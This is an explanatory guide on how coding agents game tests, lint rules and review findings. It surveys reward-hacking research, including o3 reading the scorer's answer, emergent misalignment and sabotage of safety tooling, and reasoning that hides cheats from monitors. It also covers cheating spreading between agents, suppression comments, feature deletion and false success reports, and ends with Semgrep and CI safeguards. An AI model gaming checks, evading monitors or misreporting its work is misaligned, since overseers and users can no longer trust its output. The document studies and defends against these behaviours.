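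Many wrong fixes were careless rather than deceptive. In a newer training set from NVIDIA, Rajan's method flagged 9 of 384 solutions (2.3%). Seven were incomplete or broke something else, and the other two belonged to tasks whose tests didn't check the reported bug. Training on such data rewards a model for ignoring whatever the tests leave out, which may help explain why most failures in *SpecBench* came from missed edge cases and features that didn't work together.

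Tests can also reject correct code. Rajan cites an OpenAI audit of 138 hard tasks from the benchmark SWE-bench Verified, which found that at least 59.4% had this flaw. This flaw would lower the honest pass rate in the calculation above, making the shortcut relatively more rewarding.

It is unclear how much harm the leaks do. Rajan makes no claim about their effect on training, and cites an experiment on short Python problems in which leaky tests changed scores on held-out tests by only 0.20 points. Large developers keep most of their environments private, so leak rates there could be higher or lower.

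### Do models know that they are cheating?

In March 2025, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI published a study of *chain-of-thought monitoring*, the practice of checking the reasoning a model writes before it acts for misbehaviour. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) cites the study and reports that a model trained heavily against such a monitor can learn to keep cheating and evade the monitor.

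METR's own findings from that June include a task in which OpenAI's o3 had to write a fast program for a graphics chip. Its code searched the scoring software for the correct answer, which the scorer had already calculated, and returned that. It also switched off the step that made the timing accurate, so the program seemed to run almost instantly.

o3 cheated in 0.7% of runs on METR's general software tasks, but more than 43 times as often on a set of AI research tasks, or in roughly 30% of runs. METR suggests that this was because o3 could read the whole scoring program there, though those tasks may also have been harder.

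METR then asked o3 whether its plan for the graphics program matched what the user wanted, and it answered no all ten times. On some other tasks it consistently answered yes, so it did not always identify its behaviour as cheating. An answer given afterwards also doesn't prove that the model had considered the question when it acted. However, METR built a classifier to flag cheating in o3's reasoning, and the flagged passages its staff read described the same strategies as the final output.

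Telling o3 not to cheat made almost no difference on the task where METR tried it, and o3 still planned to cheat in most of 20 runs. When the prompt said that scientists would rely on the result, o3 planned to cheat in 14 of 20 runs. METR paid people for high scores on its tasks, but knew of only one who had cheated in a comparable way.

Newer models seem to respond better to instructions not to cheat. *Reward Hacking*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's April 2026 report on Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model's cheating rate on impossible coding problems fell from 37.5% to 20.0% when it was told not to cheat. The rate for the older Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 45.0% to 37.5%.

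Developers publish such results in *system cards*, reports on how they tested a new model. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of the same model released in September, the model is less likely than its predecessors to ignore explicit constraints or falsely claim to have finished a task. Anthropic still found it working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of monitored responses. In these cases the model was trying to complete the user's task and had no separate goal.

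OpenAI tests what a model does when a task is difficult or impossible. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual safeguards went beyond the target it was allowed to work on in 48% of cases, and GPT-6 Astra did so in none. The test measures whether an agent stays within its limits, so an agent could pass it and still hard-code every answer. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also cautions that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings.

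### When cheating spreads to other behaviour

If a model learns to cheat on tests, it may learn something more general as well. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic investigated this in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, published in November 2025. The experiment had three stages:

1. They gave a model knowledge of several ways to fool coding tests, either through extra training documents or through hints in its instructions.
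2. They trained it with RL on coding tasks from Anthropic's real training programme, where those tricks worked.
3. Once the model had learned to cheat, they tested how it behaved in unrelated situations.

One trick was to end the test program early with a signal that means "success", before any failure could be recorded. The model learned to cheat, as expected, but it also began to do things nobody had trained it to do. It reasoned about harmful goals, cooperated with imagined criminals and pretended to share its developers' values, according to The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*. When the researchers asked it to help write code for their own safety study, it produced a weakened tool for detecting misbehaviour.

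Further training on human feedback only partly helped. The model behaved well in conversation but still misbehaved in programming tasks, the kind of work coding agents do.

Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting helped most. The model still cheated, but its other misbehaviour largely disappeared. Strict warnings against cheating made that misbehaviour worse. The proposed explanation is that a model rewarded for breaking a rule learns to be the kind of system that breaks rules, while one that cheats with permission doesn't. Giving this permission, a method called *inoculation prompting*, limits the side effects of cheating but does not improve the code.

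Other researchers have only partly reproduced the result. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) repeated the experiment with four open models at the UK's AI Security Institute. All four learned to cheat when the prompt described the tricks, but the cheating did not consistently lead to other kinds of misbehavior. In one test, the model works as a trading assistant and can gain influence by framing a human colleague for breaking financial rules. The worst model framed the colleague in 65% of cases in one run and 39% in another, while its misalignment scores on most other tests stayed low.

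In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) found a clearer effect in Llama-3.3-70B, another open model. After it learned to cheat on 103 short problems with incorrect tests, it misbehaved more on average across their evaluations. Models trained with inoculation prompts, or on versions of the tasks without the loopholes, misbehaved much less. Golechha and colleagues, by contrast, had found no measurable benefit from inoculation.

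Jose and Stastny also tried to inoculate the model before RL by training it on about 56,000 artificial documents that described cheating as helpful to developers. The model's output then favored cheating, even in debates, but RL made it misbehave more than a model trained without the documents. A model's statements about cheating are apparently a poor predictor of how further training will change its behavior.

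The experiments give developers a reason to care about a cheat that looks harmless in itself, but none of this shows that today's coding agents have turned to sabotage. Anthropic's monitoring of Mythos 5.1 found no overtly malicious actions.

### Gaming that passes between agents

An agent that has never trained on a shortcut can still copy one from code it reads. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) trained two small open models, with 12 and 14 billion parameters, until they cheated. The 14-billion model mostly added a settings file that makes the test software report failures as passes, while the 12-billion model mostly ended the tests early. The researchers then gave other agents a new task and showed them several of these models' passing solutions as examples.

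With ten examples, the other agents cheated at these rates:

| Agent that saw the examples | Settings file | Early exit |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84.9% | 18.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 76.7% | 19.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.5% | 14.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 17.4% | 12.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.8% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | 0.0% |

Hu and colleagues think the settings file spread more easily because it looks like part of an ordinary test setup. Some agents may therefore have copied it without intending to cheat. GPT-5.5 had a low cheating rate on its first attempt, but when it failed, saw the error messages and tried again, it cheated in 24.9% of those cases.

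Whether the habit spreads or dies out depends on how hard the work is. Hu and colleagues describe a chain in which each agent learns from the passing solutions of the one before. While gamed solutions are rare, their share changes at each step by a factor of roughly:

```
R = k × θ / u
```

Here *k* is the number of examples an agent sees, *θ* is the chance that it cheats if exactly one of them is gamed, and *u* is its success rate when none are. Suppose *k* is 5 and *θ* is 10%. On easy tasks, where *u* is 80%, R = 5 × 0.1 / 0.8 ≈ 0.6, so the share of gamed solutions shrinks at each step. On hard tasks, where *u* is 30%, R ≈ 1.7, and the share grows because there are fewer honest solutions to dilute it.

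In one chain, the comments that justified the cheat also became more common and more persuasive as the code passed from agent to agent.

The experiment used contest-style problems and deliberately supplied bad examples, so it gives no reason to expect rates like 85% in an ordinary codebase. But agents imitate existing code, so with auto-merge, one gamed test setup could become the example for every later session. In Python projects, a new or changed `conftest.py` (the settings file in this experiment) is worth reading even if nobody reads the rest of the change.

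Agents can also repeat their own cheating. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) had three models play ten games of Wordle in a row, with the answer hidden in a file. A model sometimes took several games to find the file, but after it had cheated once, it almost always cheated again. Starting a fresh session after an agent games a test might therefore help, although Roth and colleagues didn't test this.

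### Which explanation fits the evidence?

An agent might cheat because it has learned to game tests, but it might also do so because it can't solve the task, misunderstands what the user wants, or is under pressure.

Lack of ability is one reason agents cheat. When Roth and colleagues made their games harder, for example by allowing fewer guesses, most models cheated more. But in *ImpossibleBench* and *Countdown-Code*, coding agents cheated less on harder problems. This is probably because fooling a difficult program's tests takes more skill than opening a file that contains the answer.

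Lack of ability explains when agents look for another way to pass, but an agent that can't solve a task could also just say so. Training may explain why agents don't do that. Controlled experiments support this explanation. A model learns to cheat when researchers train it on tasks with loopholes, but not when they train the same model on the same kind of tasks with the loopholes closed. For commercial models the argument is indirect. METR reasons that its tasks probably resemble the ones developers use for RL, so habits from training would reappear on METR's tasks.

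Unclear instructions explain part of the cheating, and more of it for some models than for others. If misunderstanding were the only cause, an explicit ban should end the cheating. Bans reduced cheating in all five models that Roth and colleagues tested, but didn't eliminate it. Bans barely affected o3 in METR's test, but stricter instructions nearly eliminated GPT-5's cheating on the short problems in *ImpossibleBench*. In Hu and colleagues' training runs, a ban delayed cheating and made it less common, but the reward eventually led to cheating despite the ban.

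Pressure from threats seems to matter little. When Roth and colleagues told models that they would be replaced if they lost, cheating hardly changed, though the Claude and Gemini models cheated somewhat less. The difference between the fair and unfair problems in *EvilGenie* suggests that the pressure of having no honest way to pass matters much more. The calculation at the start of this section predicts the same thing, since only the shortcut earns a reward when the honest pass rate is near zero.

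Learned gaming is the best single explanation, but the other explanations are needed to account for the large differences between situations. The weakest evidence for this conclusion is from Roth and colleagues, who studied games and did only ten runs for each combination of model, game and prompt.

### What developers and users can do

Better tests in training address the cause, because a shortcut that fails the tests earns no reward, but such tests are hard to write. When Rajan had an AI model write tests to block known cheats, 61.9% of the tests failed on the correct fix. Training on those would penalize agents for correct fixes. An AI judge couldn't replace running the tests either. It declared seven of eight flawed tasks repaired, but only one was. Rajan later checked every new test against both the correct fix and the wrong one, and produced working tests for 290 of 324 wrong fixes.

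Penalties are easier to add and riskier. In the earlier example, honest attempts earn a reward 30% of the time and the shortcut 90%. Suppose a monitor catches 80% of shortcuts and cancels their reward:

```
obvious shortcut, caught 80% of the time: 0.9 × 0.2 = 18%
subtle shortcut, caught 20% of the time:  0.9 × 0.8 = 72%
```

Compared with honest work, the obvious shortcut now earns less reward, but a subtle one still earns more than twice as much. Training would reinforce the subtle shortcut if the model ever tried it. METR therefore suggests using the monitor to find loopholes and then closing them, instead of penalizing the model for using them.

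Monitors that read only a model's reasoning can also miss many cheats. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, two of the models wrote reasoning that hid or disguised about 30% of their cheats, and the other two did so for nearly all of theirs, although nobody had trained them to conceal anything. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was unusually good at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning, and took this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. Monitors should therefore examine the code as well.

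In Hu and colleagues' experiments, separate AI reviewers blocked most gamed solutions but also rejected some genuine ones. Most reviewers let more gamed solutions through when they knew the code had passed its tests, so it may be better not to show an AI reviewer the CI result.

The simplest remedy for a user is to tell the agent that it may stop and report that it can't complete a task. In *ImpossibleBench*, this worked much better for GPT-5 than for Claude Opus 4.1. Developers could also reward such reports in training, but only on tasks they know to be impossible. If a report always earned full reward, a model that solves 30% of its tasks honestly would score higher by giving up on all of them.

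A vibe coder can tell the agent something like "if a test can't pass without changing it or special-casing its inputs, stop and tell me why". With auto-merge, the agent also needs a safe way to stop. The easiest way is to leave the test failing, so that CI blocks the merge until somebody reads the explanation.

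## How do agents game lint rules and review findings?

Coding agents can make a warning disappear without fixing its cause. They can hide it from the tool, weaken the rule or delete the code that triggered it. Nobody has reliably measured how often agents silence warnings in real projects, so the evidence is mostly anecdotal. Deletion is better documented. In one experiment, a strong model working alone removed the feature it was supposed to repair in 35% of runs.

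### How a warning disappears while its cause remains

In the online shop, the security scanner Semgrep might flag a line that puts whatever the customer types into the discount box straight into a database command. An agent can repair the line or silence the warning:

```python
# Flagged: the customer's text becomes part of the command
db.execute("SELECT percent FROM discounts WHERE code = '" + code + "'")

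# Real repair: the database receives the text separately, as data
db.execute("SELECT percent FROM discounts WHERE code = ?", (code,))

# Empty repair: the hole remains, but Semgrep skips the line
db.execute("SELECT percent FROM discounts WHERE code = '" + code + "'")  # nosemgrep
```

In the flagged version, a customer who types `' OR '1'='1` makes the condition true for every row and could get a discount without knowing a code. The same input works on the empty repair. The two repairs look the same in CI because neither produces a warning.

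Other shortcuts don't need a comment:

| Shortcut | Example | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Relaxed setting | The agent raises the complexity limit from 10 to 30 | The tangled function, and permission to write more of them |
| Permissive type | The agent gives an order the type `any` | A misspelled field that the compiler no longer reports |
| Arbitrary split | The agent cuts a long function in half | The same decisions, in two places |
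| Feature deletion | The agent removes the discount box | A shop without discounts |

Relaxing a lint setting can hide many warnings with a one-line change. *Quieting the Static* (2023), a study of Java projects from before coding agents, found that suppressions in configuration files usually cover a larger group of warnings than those written in the code.

Arbitrary splits are the hardest to detect. A price function with 12 decision points has a complexity of 13. If an agent moves the second half into a function called `final_price_part_2`, each half has six decision points and a complexity of 7, under a limit of 10. Anyone who changes the prices still has to follow all 12 decisions. A useful split would give each function its own job, such as checking whether a discount code is valid or calculating the discount, but either kind of split passes the linter.

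An agent can also leave the warning in place and claim that the check passed. In *AgentLens* (2026), 13 of 32 reviews of agents' work found overstated or unverifiable claims, including reports of success after a formatting or build-rule check had failed. Running the check again in CI would expose a false report of success.

### When silencing a warning is right

Static-analysis tools raise many false alarms, and "fixing" one can break a program. Joos, Bouzenia and Pradel (2025), in *CodeCureAgent*, built an agent that decides whether a warning is real before it changes anything. It has to answer three questions:

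1. Does the rule really apply here?
2. Might the developer have broken it on purpose?
3. Is a fix possible without breaking the program?

The agent then repairs the code if it considers the warning real and suppresses the warning if it doesn't. Joos and colleagues tested the agent on 1,000 warnings from 106 Java projects, and it classified 304 as false alarms.

In one project, the tool reported an unused field and recommended deleting it. Another library was generating code that used the field, so deleting the field would have broken the program. In another project, a function called `compareNewerIsGreater` passed two versions to `compareNewerIsLower` in reverse order. The tool flagged this as a possible mistake, but the function was meant to reverse them. The agent looked up every use of both functions and then added the comment `//NOSONAR Intentional param inversion` to that line.

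This suppression is a good model because it covers one line and gives a reason. Joos and colleagues told the agent to prefer it to an annotation on a whole class, which could also hide warnings about code that somebody adds later. However, `NOSONAR` still silences every rule on the line.

The agent's final checks are much better at catching bad repairs than bad suppressions. It builds the project, confirms the warning is gone and no new ones have appeared, and runs the tests. A suppression comment normally passes all three checks, whether or not the warning was real. One of the researchers inspected 100 warnings that the agent had called false alarms and found that 19 were real. The agent used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model from 2025, and the sample gave rare rules as much weight as common ones, so the error rate in practice could be quite different today.

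Even a better model's explanation could not prove that a warning is safe to dismiss. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III* (2026) points out that one run that triggers the error confirms a warning, but dismissing the warning means claiming that no possible run can trigger it. The paper's tool, EVIDENT, uses the model only to gather the relevant code, and dismisses a warning only if a precise analyser can rule the error out. It found a vulnerability that both AI filtering and human review had missed.

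### Obeying a false alarm

Agents that never dismiss a warning cause a different problem. In *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation*, Lunghi, Djire and colleagues (2026) ran Semgrep after each line a model wrote. When Semgrep flagged a line, their software removed it, added the alert to the prompt and let the model continue.

Some tasks called for web applications that accept connections from other machines, but Semgrep has a rule against the setting that allows this. The prompt told the models to follow a recommendation only if it did not conflict with the task, but they removed the required setting in 79 of 83 cases. Without it, an application typically accepts connections only from the machine it runs on, so it can appear to work until somebody deploys it.

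Clearing alerts also improved security much less than it reduced alerts. On tasks chosen because they tend to trigger alerts, the share of DeepSeek-V4.1-flash's programs that worked and had no alerts rose from 10.0% to 57.1%. The share that worked and were secure, according to an AI judge, rose only from 52.5% to 64.4%. Some flagged programs were already secure, which explains part of the difference. Others lost their alerts but stayed insecure.

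Lunghi and colleagues tested four such methods on three models. All 12 combinations of method and model significantly increased the share of programs that worked and raised no alerts, but only two significantly increased the share that worked and were secure. The models wrote single programs without an agent's tools, and two of the three were older Qwen models, so a current coding agent might handle warnings better.

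### How often do agents suppress warnings?

*An Empirical Study of Suppressed Static Analysis Warnings* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) provides a reasonable baseline for how people suppress warnings. It found 7,357 suppressions in 46 popular Python projects, or 1.1 per 1,000 lines. The most common reason was a false alarm, at 34.4% of cases. In another 26.8%, developers agreed with the warning but chose not to fix it, for example because the fix was a lot of work for little benefit.

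No comparable study has counted the suppression comments that agents add to real projects. The closest measurement is of type usage. *Mining Type Constructs Using Patterns in AI-Generated Code* (Lee, Hassan and Hindle, 2026) compared 545 agent-written and 269 human-written pull requests that changed types in TypeScript code. The agents' pull requests added an average of 2.16 `any` types each, compared with 0.24 for the human ones. Agents also more often used other constructs that bypass type checks.

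The ninefold difference probably overstates how much more readily agents loosen types. Lee and colleagues did not adjust for the size of the pull requests or the kind of task, and agents that write more code have more chances to use `any`. The agents also differed from one another, with Cursor adding about two and a half `any` types for each one it removed and Copilot removing more than it added. Not every `any` replaces a warning, since a programmer may use it for data whose structure is unknown.

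The only direct count of agents' suppressions comes from an unsigned, undated web page, *code quality signals analysis*. It reports 2,283 suppression comments in 4,656 agent sessions, and workarounds in 71.6% of 1,304 sessions with errors. The page doesn't explain how it identified workarounds or whether it excluded comments that were already in the code when the agent read it. One of its percentages is above 100 because it counts some sessions more than once. The figures are anecdotal and not reliable enough to use as rates.

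### Deleting the feature to remove the fault

Feature deletion has been easier to study, because researchers can plant a fault in a new feature and see whether the feature remains. Wynter (2026), in *Fixed or Deleted?*, prepared 25 pull requests with 31 planted defects in ten open-source projects in C++, Rust, Python, TypeScript and Java. Five more pull requests had no defect.

Most of the defects broke a project's own rules. For example, the part of a program that stores data might import code from the part that displays web pages, or a new command might lack a required test. Such code can work correctly, so ordinary tests usually don't detect the problem.

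Three Claude models worked on each pull request in Claude Code, five times in each of three setups:

1. Working alone, the agent reviewed the change against the project's conventions and fixed any problems it found.
2. In the second setup, it received findings from CodeAssure, a commercial checker. Each finding gave the location of a violation and the goal of the repair, but not the code to write.
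3. The third setup added a deletion check. If the agent removed a file that the pull request had added, CodeAssure reported this as a problem too.

With CodeAssure, the agent could take a second session if problems remained. A run counted as repaired only if all its planted defects were gone, the code compiled and the feature was still there. Each percentage below comes from 125 runs:

| Model and setup | Repaired | Runs that removed the feature | Average cost |
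|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5, alone | 26% | 13 | $0.18 |
| Haiku 4.5, findings only | 54% | 19 | $0.37 |
| Haiku 4.5, findings and deletion check | 69% | 7 | $0.42 |
| Sonnet 5.5, alone | 46% | 31 | $0.06 |
| Sonnet 5.5, findings only | 70% | 29 | $0.14 |
| Sonnet 5.5, findings and deletion check | 90% | 2 | $0.17 |
| Fable 5.1, alone | 45% | 44 | $0.91 |
| Fable 5.1, findings only | 85% | 17 | $1.22 |
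| Fable 5.1, findings and deletion check | 93% | 0 | $1.73 |

Fable, the largest model, removed the feature most often when it worked alone. It repaired the defect in 56 of 125 runs and removed the feature in another 44, so the defect was gone in 100. A test that checked only whether the defect was gone would give Fable 80% and Sonnet 72%, even though the two repaired it about equally often.

An agent told to "fix any problems this pull request introduces" can literally comply by deleting the code that causes them. If the shop's new gift-card file breaks a rule about database access, deleting the file ends the violation, but repairing it means moving the database code elsewhere and keeping gift cards working. Wynter suggests that a more capable agent may be more willing to take large actions, but did not test this.

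The agents often failed because they didn't know the rule. Working alone, they repaired nearly every defect visible in the code itself, such as a renamed function that other code still called by its old name. They succeeded on layering rules and required tests in only 5 to 19 of 45 runs, depending on the model. With findings and the deletion check, they succeeded in 35 to 45 runs, though Wynter had not yet tested whether these repairs compiled.

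Telling the agents where the fault was did not reliably stop them from deleting the feature. Without the deletion check, Sonnet deleted it almost as often as when working alone, and Haiku deleted it more often than when working alone. The check reduced deletions from 19 to 7 for Haiku, from 29 to 2 for Sonnet and from 17 to 0 for Fable. It also raised the cost by 13% to 42%, because agents needed more second sessions. For Fable, the check changed the repair rate so little that the difference could be chance, partly because nine of the rewrites it made instead of deletions did not compile.

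Wynter is affiliated with the company that sells CodeAssure, and the same team planted the defects, configured the checker with each project's rules and wrote the scoring program. Real projects often have less complete rules, so the improvement from findings would probably be smaller there. The two main setups also had different instructions, and only agents with CodeAssure could take a second session. The conflict of interest matters less for the 44 deletions, because Fable made those without the checker.

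The agents could not compile code or run tests either, which probably made careful repairs harder. Ordinary coding agents can usually do both.

### Changes to code that was already correct

Five of the pull requests had no defects, so the agents had nothing to fix. Working alone, Haiku still edited the code in 64% of runs, Sonnet in 100% and Fable in 80%. In its other five runs, Fable deleted the feature. Agents with CodeAssure never changed the code.

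The checker should not get all the credit for this restraint, because the agents' instructions also differed. The agents working alone were told to review a change and fix its problems, which may suggest that there are some. The others were told to fix the reported findings, and there were none. Still, a vibe coder who regularly asks an agent to "review this and fix any issues" should expect it to edit code that was already correct, and each edit can cause a regression.

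### Loopholes that the deletion check missed

The deletion check detected only missing files. In one run, Haiku emptied a file instead of deleting it, so the check did not report the change.

A less visible loophole appeared in two Python pull requests. Each contained a *validator* (code that rejects bad input) that broke a layering rule by importing code from another part of the program. In 21 runs across all the setups, the agent kept the file but deleted the validator. This satisfied the rule and the code compiled, but the input was no longer checked. In the online shop, an agent could do the same to the code that rejects negative quantities. The owner would soon notice if gift cards disappeared, but might not notice the missing check until somebody ordered a negative quantity.

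Agents can also rely too much on a checker's list of problems. One pull request broke four calls to the same function, but CodeAssure reported only one of them. In four of five runs with the deletion check, Haiku fixed that call and stopped. It had fixed all four calls every time when working alone. Sonnet and Fable avoided the problem in every run by changing the function so the old calls worked again. CodeAssure's developers have since changed the checker to report all four calls.

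### Comparison with GitHub Copilot's review

AI reviewers are a more common source of findings. Wynter had GitHub Copilot review the same pull requests and passed its comments to Haiku and Sonnet. Wynter left out one pull request because Copilot repeatedly failed to review it, and ran each model three times on the other 24.

| Model | Alone | With Copilot's review | With CodeAssure |
|---|---|---|---|
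| Haiku 4.5 | 26% | 32% | 69% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 46% | 46% | 90% |

Copilot's review made no significant difference to the number of repairs. On the correct pull requests, both models edited the code in response to its comments in 12 of 15 runs.

The comparison favored CodeAssure, which had each project's rules, including the types of rule that the planted defects broke, while Copilot reviewed the changes against general good practice. Nine free static-analysis tools without those rules did poorly too. Teams can give Copilot their own rules, but Wynter did not test this. The agents also had only one session to act on Copilot's comments. The results are good evidence that an agent needs to know a project's rules, but much weaker evidence that one product is better than another.

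### Safeguards for rules and suppressions

The first safeguard is to stop agents from changing the rules they must follow. In Wynter's experiment, the agents could read the projects' rule files but not edit them. A project can do the same, or have CI block any pull request that changes the linter's settings until a person approves it. It also helps if CI takes the settings from the main branch, so that a pull request can't relax the rules for its own check.

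CI can also count new suppressions. This command lists the lines with common suppression comments that a branch adds to the main codebase:

```bash
git diff main...HEAD | grep -E '^\+.*(noqa|type: ignore|pylint: disable|nosec|nosemgrep|NOSONAR|@ts-ignore|@ts-expect-error|eslint-disable)'
```

It doesn't detect arbitrary splits or new `any` types, which need a separate lint rule or a reader to catch. It also misses older suppressions that hide new problems. Hu and colleagues found a comment at the top of a file that first hid three warnings and later hid another 56. About half of the suppressions they checked in ten projects no longer hid anything. Pylint can report these unused suppressions, but the option is off by default.

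Another way to find hidden warnings is to run the scanner twice, once normally and once with suppressions turned off. Semgrep's `--disable-nosem` option turns them off. *Where AI Vulnerability Discovery Harnesses Go Quiet* (2026) describes a Cisco security tool that runs Semgrep without this option. The tool flags the dangerous line `return eval(data)` but not the same line followed by `# nosemgrep`, and its reports neither show nor count what it skipped.

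Some tools require a reason for each suppression. thai-lint's *lazy ignores linter* flags suppression comments that have no recorded justification, and Microsoft (2025) has extended its C++ analysis tool so that developers can track and justify suppressions. A reviewer can check a written reason, but an agent can easily invent a plausible one. Lunghi and colleagues propose that a model should either fix a finding or justify the flagged behaviour against the specification. This is stricter than accepting "false positive" as a reason, because a reviewer can look up whether the specification requires that behaviour. With auto-merge, a new suppression should block the merge until somebody has made that check.

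Finally, a project should report deletions separately from repairs. Comparing the finished branch with the main codebase doesn't reveal the deletion of a file that was new in the pull request. If one session adds the gift-card file and the next deletes it, the file appears in neither version. CI has to compare the code before and after each repair session, and should list removed functions and validators as well as files.

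## What do Semgrep and other static-analysis tools catch and miss?

Static-analysis tools are good at finding faults with a recognisable form in the code, such as an undefined name, an empty error handler or customer input inside a database command. Their default rules miss most violations of a project's own conventions. In an experiment from November 2026, nine free tools together found 8 of 31 planted defects. Static analysis cannot determine whether a program does what its owner wanted.

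### How Semgrep matches code

The simplest way to look for a dangerous line is a text search. Python's `eval` function runs text as code, so a team might search for `eval(`. The search also finds comments that mention `eval(` and harmless functions with names like `retrieval(`. It misses `eval (user_input)`, which works the same way despite the space before the bracket.

Semgrep avoids these mistakes by *parsing* the code, which means turning the text into a syntax tree that records what each piece of code is and how the pieces fit together. A simplified tree for `db.execute(command, limit)` looks like this:

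```
function call
├── function: db.execute
└── arguments
    ├── command
    └── limit
```

A Semgrep rule contains a pattern that looks like ordinary code. Semgrep parses both the pattern and the program into syntax trees, then reports every place where the pattern's tree matches part of the program's. The pattern `eval(...)` therefore matches calls to `eval` regardless of spacing, but not comments that mention `eval` or longer names that contain it.

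Semgrep's *Rule pattern syntax* describes two symbols that make patterns flexible. An *ellipsis*, `...`, stands for zero or more items. The pattern `requests.get(..., verify=False, ...)` finds web requests that turn off the security certificate check, wherever that setting appears among the arguments. A *metavariable*, such as `$X`, stands for one piece of code and must match the same code each time it appears in a pattern. The pattern `assert $X == $X` would find the empty test that compares the shop's price function with itself, but not a real test that compares the price with 90.

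However, if that empty test is in a folder called `tests`, Semgrep won't scan it, because the default settings skip common test folders, according to Semgrep's *Ignore files, folders, and code*. To include them, a project needs its own `.semgrepignore` file that doesn't list those folders.

Semgrep also recognises some code that looks different but means the same. A pattern for `subprocess.Popen(...)` finds the function even if the program imports it under another name, and a pattern for a hardcoded password finds one that the program first stores in a constant. But in an example from Semgrep's *Test rules*, a program sets `totally_safe_eval = eval` and then calls `totally_safe_eval(user_input)`, and the rule for `eval` misses that call.

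### Following customer input to the database

Some faults involve several lines that are harmless by themselves. *Taint analysis* follows untrusted data through the program to find out whether it reaches a dangerous place. In the online shop, the data might take this route:

```python
def discount_page():
    code = request.form.get("code")
    command = "SELECT percent FROM discounts WHERE code = '" + code + "'"
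    return db.execute(command)
```

A taint rule has to name at least one *source*, where untrusted data enters, and one *sink*, where it can do harm. Here the source is `request.form.get(...)` and the sink is the first argument of `db.execute`. As Semgrep's *Taint analysis overview* explains, the analysis then works forward from the source:

1. The call to `request.form.get` matches the source, so Semgrep marks its result as tainted.
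2. The assignment passes the taint on to `code`.
3. Joining `code` to other text makes `command` tainted as well.
4. `command` reaches the sink, so Semgrep reports a finding and shows the route the data took.

The rule's author has to choose the sink carefully. The safe version of this line passes the customer's text to the database as a separate second argument, so a rule that treats every argument as a sink will probably flag the safe version too.

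A rule can also name *sanitizers*, which are functions that make data safe. Semgrep treats any code that matches a sanitizer pattern as safe and doesn't check what the function does. If the rule lists `clean_code(...)` as a sanitizer, an agent can clear the finding by writing a `clean_code` function that returns its input unchanged.

The free version of Semgrep follows tainted data only within one function. Suppose an agent tidies the shop's code by moving the database command into a helper:

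```python
def find_discount(code):
    command = "SELECT percent FROM discounts WHERE code = '" + code + "'"
    return db.execute(command)

def discount_page():
    return find_discount(request.form.get("code"))
```

The security hole is the same, but the source and the sink are now in different functions, so the free version no longer reports it. The agent may not have intended to hide anything. A cruder rule could flag every database command built by joining text, wherever the text comes from. It would still find the hole, but it would also flag commands that contain no customer input.

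### What the paid version adds

Semgrep calls the free version Community Edition and the commercial one AppSec Platform. They differ mainly in how far they follow data and in what happens after a scan:

| Feature | Community Edition | AppSec Platform |
|---|---|---|
| Writing your own rules | Yes | Yes |
| Taint analysis | Within one function | Across functions and files |
| Rules written by Semgrep's research team | No | Yes |
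| Describing unusual routes that taint can take | No | Yes |
| Recording why somebody dismissed a finding | No | Yes |
| Blocking pull requests | With your own CI script | Built in |

Analysis across files works for only some languages. It also needs more memory, and Semgrep recommends at least 8 GB per processor core.

The platform's main code scanner is free for up to ten contributors, so someone who vibe codes alone can use the deeper analysis without paying. It would find the hole in the online shop example above, which a shallower analysis would miss.

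### A rule for error handlers that hide failures

Error handlers that catch everything are the most common smell in Liu and colleagues' AI-written commits. The following rule looks for handlers that catch every ordinary exception and return a default value:

```yaml
rules:
  - id: swallowed-exception
    languages: [python]
    severity: MEDIUM
    message: >-
      This handler catches every exception and returns a default value.
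      Catch only the errors you expect and let the others through.
    pattern-either:
      - pattern: |
          try:
              ...
          except:
              return ...
      - pattern: |
          try:
              ...
          except Exception:
              return ...
      - pattern: |
          try:
              ...
          except Exception as $ERROR:
              return ...
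```

A rule needs tests just as other code does. Semgrep's own test format uses comments to mark where the rule should and shouldn't report something:

```python
import json

def load_discounts(path):
    # ruleid: swallowed-exception
    try:
        return json.load(open(path))
    except Exception:
        return {}

def load_theme(path):
    # ok: swallowed-exception
    try:
        return json.load(open(path))
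    except FileNotFoundError:
        return {}

def payment_service_is_up():
    # todook: swallowed-exception
    try:
        payments.ping()
        return True
    except Exception:
        return False

def load_gift_cards(path):
    cards = {}
    # todoruleid: swallowed-exception
    try:
        cards = json.load(open(path))
    except Exception:
        pass
    return cards
```

If the two files are `rules/swallowed-exception.yaml` and `rules/swallowed-exception.py`, the command `semgrep --test rules/` compares the rule's findings with the comments.

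The rule correctly flags `load_discounts`, which returns an empty list if the discount file is damaged, so every customer pays full price and nobody learns why. It correctly ignores `load_theme`, which handles only one specific error, a missing file.

The rule's match on `payment_service_is_up` is a false alarm. The function reports whether the payment service responds, so it should return `False` when anything goes wrong. The `todook` comment marks code that the rule flags but ideally shouldn't.

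The Semgrep rule misses `load_gift_cards`, as the `todoruleid` comment records. The function hides a damaged file just as `load_discounts` does, but it returns the default after the handler instead of inside it. The linter Ruff can catch this case with its rule for handlers that do nothing, which Ruff's maker, Astral, describes in *try-except-pass (S110)*.

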